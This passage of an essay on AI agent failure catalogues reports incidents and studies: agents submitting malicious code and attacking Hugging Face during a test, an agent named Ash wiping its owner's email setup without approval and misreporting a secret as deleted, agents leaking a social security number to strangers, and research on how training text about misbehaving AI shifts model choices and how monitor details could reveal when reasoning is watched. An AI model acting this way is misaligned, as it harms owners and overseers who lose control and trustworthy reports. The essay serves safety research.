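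*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, and that the effects may be gradual only at first. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives more weight to AI systems that improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. They also expect AI to be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander sees no reason to think evolution brought human abilities near the maximum. If he is right, defences that rely on human judgement are weaker than they seem.

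The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. An ordinary defence worked when a human maintainer rejected the malicious code from AISI's agent. But the follow-up also claims that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that mostly used an unreleased model. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in June, but this did not lead to a redesign that prevented the attack.

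Narayanan and Kapoor's case for stronger defences outside the model is convincing, even if one doubts their other claims. Their argument that dangerous systems will become apparent early is weaker, because it works only if people recognise a small failure as a warning.

### What a list leads people to overlook

Lists can also make their users overconfident. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how likely each was. Some got a tree with several major branches missing. They should have added the probability of the missing branches to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. Both groups apparently believed the tree was nearly complete.

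A team that lists failures from memory may also spend most of its effort on the vivid ones. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and an agent that blackmails an engineer is easier to remember than one that deletes a folder.

One remedy is to test without a list of expected failures. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, permanent storage and unrestricted command-line access, and connected them to chat servers. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents fail in any way they liked. The team describes 11 cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents resisted.

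A researcher tested whether an agent called Ash would reveal a secret to its owner. She emailed it a made-up password, which Ash did not reveal. She then asked Ash to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting messages, so with her approval it wiped its whole local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the online mailbox. The owner, who had not approved the wipe, had to reinstall the email software.

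A test that recorded only whether Ash revealed the password would have counted this as a pass. Another agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but supplied it when the stranger asked for the whole email. A checklist with the entry "refuses to disclose social security numbers" could have missed that too.

Even a correct refusal can mislead. A researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner and said that a thief had taken over the owner's chat account. The story was false, and both agents rejected it. But they checked it by asking the chat account, and a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer.

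Shapira and colleagues say their method is well suited to finding "unknown unknowns". Most of the general kinds of failure they found, such as obeying strangers and leaking private data, were already familiar, but they came about in unexpected ways, as with the disclosures of the summer. The study can't show how often such failures would happen, because the researchers were trying to find examples. The five failed attacks also don't show that the agents were safe against them, since several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

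The objection from overconfidence therefore supports testing for failures that aren't on the list, but it is a weak reason to have no list. Without one, Ash's owner would have no record to help prevent the same loss next time. A developer can reduce the false assurance by putting a row for "everything else" at the top of the list, with its own estimate and safeguards.

### Can describing a failure make it more likely?

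Language models learn from text on the internet, which includes research papers, news and fiction about AI systems that misbehave. A model may learn from this text that AI systems typically misbehave. If so, every published catalogue of failures could make those failures slightly more likely.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a small model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary text, and the second from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave all four models questions in which an AI system had to choose between a good and a bad action. They had written invented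 documents to match some of these questions but not others.

| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of bad behaviour made it more common by only six percentage points, and only on questions that resembled the documents. The third version was no worse than a model choosing at random, which would be wrong 50% of the time with two options. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, although the filter took out much more than lists of failures. Descriptions of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the other questions.

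Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. After this, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it can already recognise. However, when the researchers added the documents only towards the end of the initial training, the increase in bad choices persisted after the later training.

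These models were far less capable than current agents, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of acting. In OpenAI's experiments with similar documents, the benefit faded on tests of agents. The harm may fade as well, but nobody has shown that it does.

How a document describes a failure seems to matter more than whether it mentions one. Many of the helpful documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment described an AI system that considered the bad action and rejected it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which models that had learned to cheat on tasks began to misbehave more widely. Training documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad in general stopped the misbehaviour from spreading.

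The worry is therefore a reason to write lists differently. An entry about a deleted backup could also include what a good agent would have done, such as asking the receptionist before deleting a folder it could not identify. Details of how monitors work are a separate problem, because a model could use them to figure out when somebody is reading its reasoning. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may want to filter such details out of the training text. Filtering would not stop an agent with internet access from looking them up while it works, as OpenAI's agents looked up the published description of their own test.
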